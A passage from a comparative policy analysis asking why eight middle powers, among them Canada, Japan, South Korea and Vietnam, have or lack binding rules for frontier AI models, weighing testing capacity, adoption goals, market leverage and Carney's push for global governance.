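The scope of the first drafts fits well with when they were written. Canada's 2019 directive grades government decisions. AIDA, introduced in June 2022, initially covered high-impact systems and gained duties for general-purpose systems only in late 2023. Singapore's 2020 framework also graded decisions, while its 2024 framework focused much more on the model. Australia's 2024 proposals and Vietnam's 2025 draft both covered general-purpose models from the start.

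The drafting date explains the final rules less well. Japan's 2025 Act, India's 2025 guidelines and Vietnam's final law all came long after ChatGPT's release, yet none has a separate duty for frontier models. The date helps explain what officials considered including, but not what politicians later removed.

### The capacity to test

To use a capability trigger, a government needs people who can test AI models for dangerous abilities. Governments without such people would be expected to prefer something easier to check, such as training compute or a list of uses. Vietnam's list of uses fits this prediction, as does South Korea's reliance on training compute and companies' own test results. Australia dropped its proposed guardrails before its AI safety institute had opened.

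Japan and Canada fit this explanation poorly. Japan has had an AI safety institute since February 2024, and Canada is spending C$50 million to expand its own, but neither country has a legal duty that is triggered by a test result. South Korea's rule fits only partly, because officials must still judge whether its other two conditions are met.

The lack of a rule may also limit an institute's capacity. An institute has less reason to hire biologists and security experts if no law depends on their findings, and it can't practise on unreleased models unless developers grant access. Limited capacity is a good reason to start with a modest rule, but not to go without one, because a government could require the developer to test and pay for an outside review.

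### The wish for faster adoption

Governments that want businesses to use AI quickly are likely to avoid duties that make it expensive or legally uncertain. Almost all the governments here want this. Canada has its 60% target, Japan wants to be the friendliest country for AI, and supporters of India's guidelines praise how quickly start-ups can deploy products. South Korea and Vietnam also promote AI in the same laws that regulate it.

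If all eight governments want faster AI adoption, that goal cannot explain why South Korea and Vietnam passed binding laws while Australia and Singapore did not.

Concern about slowing AI adoption explains the lack of general AI rules better than the lack of frontier rules. Australia's guardrails would have applied to banks, hospitals and employers, and some might have delayed using AI as a result. A capability trigger would apply to a few developers. It might raise prices or delay the strongest models, but businesses that only use AI, such as a restaurant with a booking chatbot, would have nothing to file.

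Canada's own figures support some regulation. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and the government says low trust and a lack of training are holding back adoption. It uses this argument for new privacy and online safety laws, and could also use it for requiring safety tests of frontier models.

### Leverage without a leading developer

A country that hosts no leading developer can still impose legal duties on foreign ones. South Korea's Act already covers companies abroad whose AI affects Korean users, and the ministry can suspend a dangerous service. A similar law could require a developer to pass a capability test before it sells a model in the country.

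The developer would then weigh the cost of compliance against the value of the market. Suppose testing and delay would cost $100 million a year and the developer earns $40 million a year in profit from the country. It would do better to leave. If four such countries agreed to accept the same test results, the developer would do better to comply, because the $100 million cost would be less than the $160 million in profit it would lose by leaving all four.

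The threat of a ban works best against a closed model that people reach through the developer's own service. A developer that publishes the weights may have no local sales to lose, and people can download copies from abroad. Even a successful ban would not keep out a disease that someone made elsewhere with the model's help. It would also deprive the country's businesses of a tool they want.

Dependence on foreign models became obvious in June 2026, when an American export ban forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that the ban cut off every user outside the United States, including in allied countries. Prime Minister Mark Carney called this "model risk" and urged countries to "build out and diversify". The United States can stop the supply of models altogether, which weakens a middle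 power's threat to close its market.

Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. The ban is a strong counterexample, at least for the United States. The argument is more convincing for countries that have to ask developers for early access.

Procurement is a gentler form of leverage because a government can, without a new statute, refuse to buy a model unless the developer shares its test results. Canada already plans to act as an "anchor customer" to help domestic AI companies grow, and it could attach safety conditions to those contracts. But developers that don't want the contracts can ignore the conditions, and others might sell the government a safer version than they sell to everyone else.

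Joint action would help most. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but together they can preserve real technological choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a growing recognition that they need to cooperate and calls for Britain to help. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has also proposed working with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning.

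Canada has 11 recent partnerships that cover AI, according to its strategy. Sharing testing with these partners would spread the cost and give developers more to lose by refusing it, but the partners would first have to agree on a threshold and on what happens when a model crosses it.

Wider groups will find that harder. All eight governments except India's belong to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), as does the United States. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of APEC's senior officials' meeting, described members as focused on safe deployment and responsible application. That language fits rules on how AI is used better than limits on what developers may build.

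If a duty is triggered by a model's capabilities, middle powers can enforce it when the model is sold in their markets, especially if they act together. They would find it much harder to enforce while a developer abroad is training the model or using it internally.

### Global controls abroad, none at home

In September 2026 Carney proposed a global "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That body coordinates national financial regulators, and its members apply its standards through their own laws and rules. Carney also signed the Call for Control. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" and cited dangers to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

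Carney's proposals on global AI governance have few details so far. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that Canada's official account of his meeting with the Chinese president includes no mechanism or timetable. It also cites an AFP report that Carney proposed ways to monitor AI and to share lessons from incidents.

On a charitable reading, Carney has focused on international agreement because Canada's effort can do the most good there. The most dangerous models mainly come from the United States and China, so a Canadian statute would do little to control how developers train them. It might drive investment away while leaving Canadians exposed to the same models. An international agreement would spread the cost among countries, and Canada could legislate once others had committed to do the same. According to Samson, representatives of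 other countries and international organisations want Canada to do more but can't say so publicly. Samson also says that few countries are able to start such conversations.

Canada has also invested $150 million in work by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to build safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026).

A critic could say that a call for global rules lets a leader appear responsible without upsetting investors or domestic companies. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort to create the new board, Solomon pointed to Bengio's funding and to domestic legislation, including the proposed chatbot rules. Those rules deal mainly with how chatbots treat their users, not with help in making weapons. The C$50 million for the safety institute is only about 2% of the national strategy's cost, which The Next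 Web puts at $2.3 billion. Global News quotes one reply, "Go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge," to anyone wondering how well the industry's voluntary standards work.

The charitable reading explains why Canada would not want the world's strictest law, but not why the government has not sought a legal power for its institute to demand test results from companies that sell frontier models in Canada. Such a power would cost little and would help any international board, which would need national regulators to carry out its standards. The critical reading is more convincing on this point, although it would be much less so if Canada promised to legislate once other countries agreed on a threshold.

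Australia and Singapore have a similar gap. They signed the Call but have no binding rule for frontier models at home. Japan, which appears on the Dutch list of signatories to the Paris Declaration, has no enforceable rule either. South Korea has a binding rule but signed neither text. Among these eight governments, then, signing a statement about frontier models in 2026 did not indicate that a government had enacted a rule for them.

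### How much eight cases can show

Five explanations that are each either true or false of a country can combine in 32 ways, and eight countries can cover at most a quarter of them. Only South Korea has a binding trigger meant for the most advanced models, so anything distinctive about South Korea could look like the cause.

The cases are not independent, either. South Korea took its numerical threshold from the United States, Vietnam drew on European concepts, and Australia adapted Canada's definition of general-purpose AI. The evidence is also uneven. Canadian ministers explain their choices in interviews, while Vietnam's state news agency gave no specific reason for dropping the rules on models.

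Comparing each country with its own past is more informative. Australia, Canada and Vietnam proposed duties for general-purpose models and then abandoned them. None lost a leading developer in the meantime, and the date drafting began was fixed, so neither the presence of a developer nor the drafting date explains the reversals. Australia and Canada were also adding to their testing capacity. Outside pressure and the wish for faster adoption are more plausible explanations, but both grew at about the same time. Cabinet papers might show which mattered more, but governments usually keep them secret for many years.
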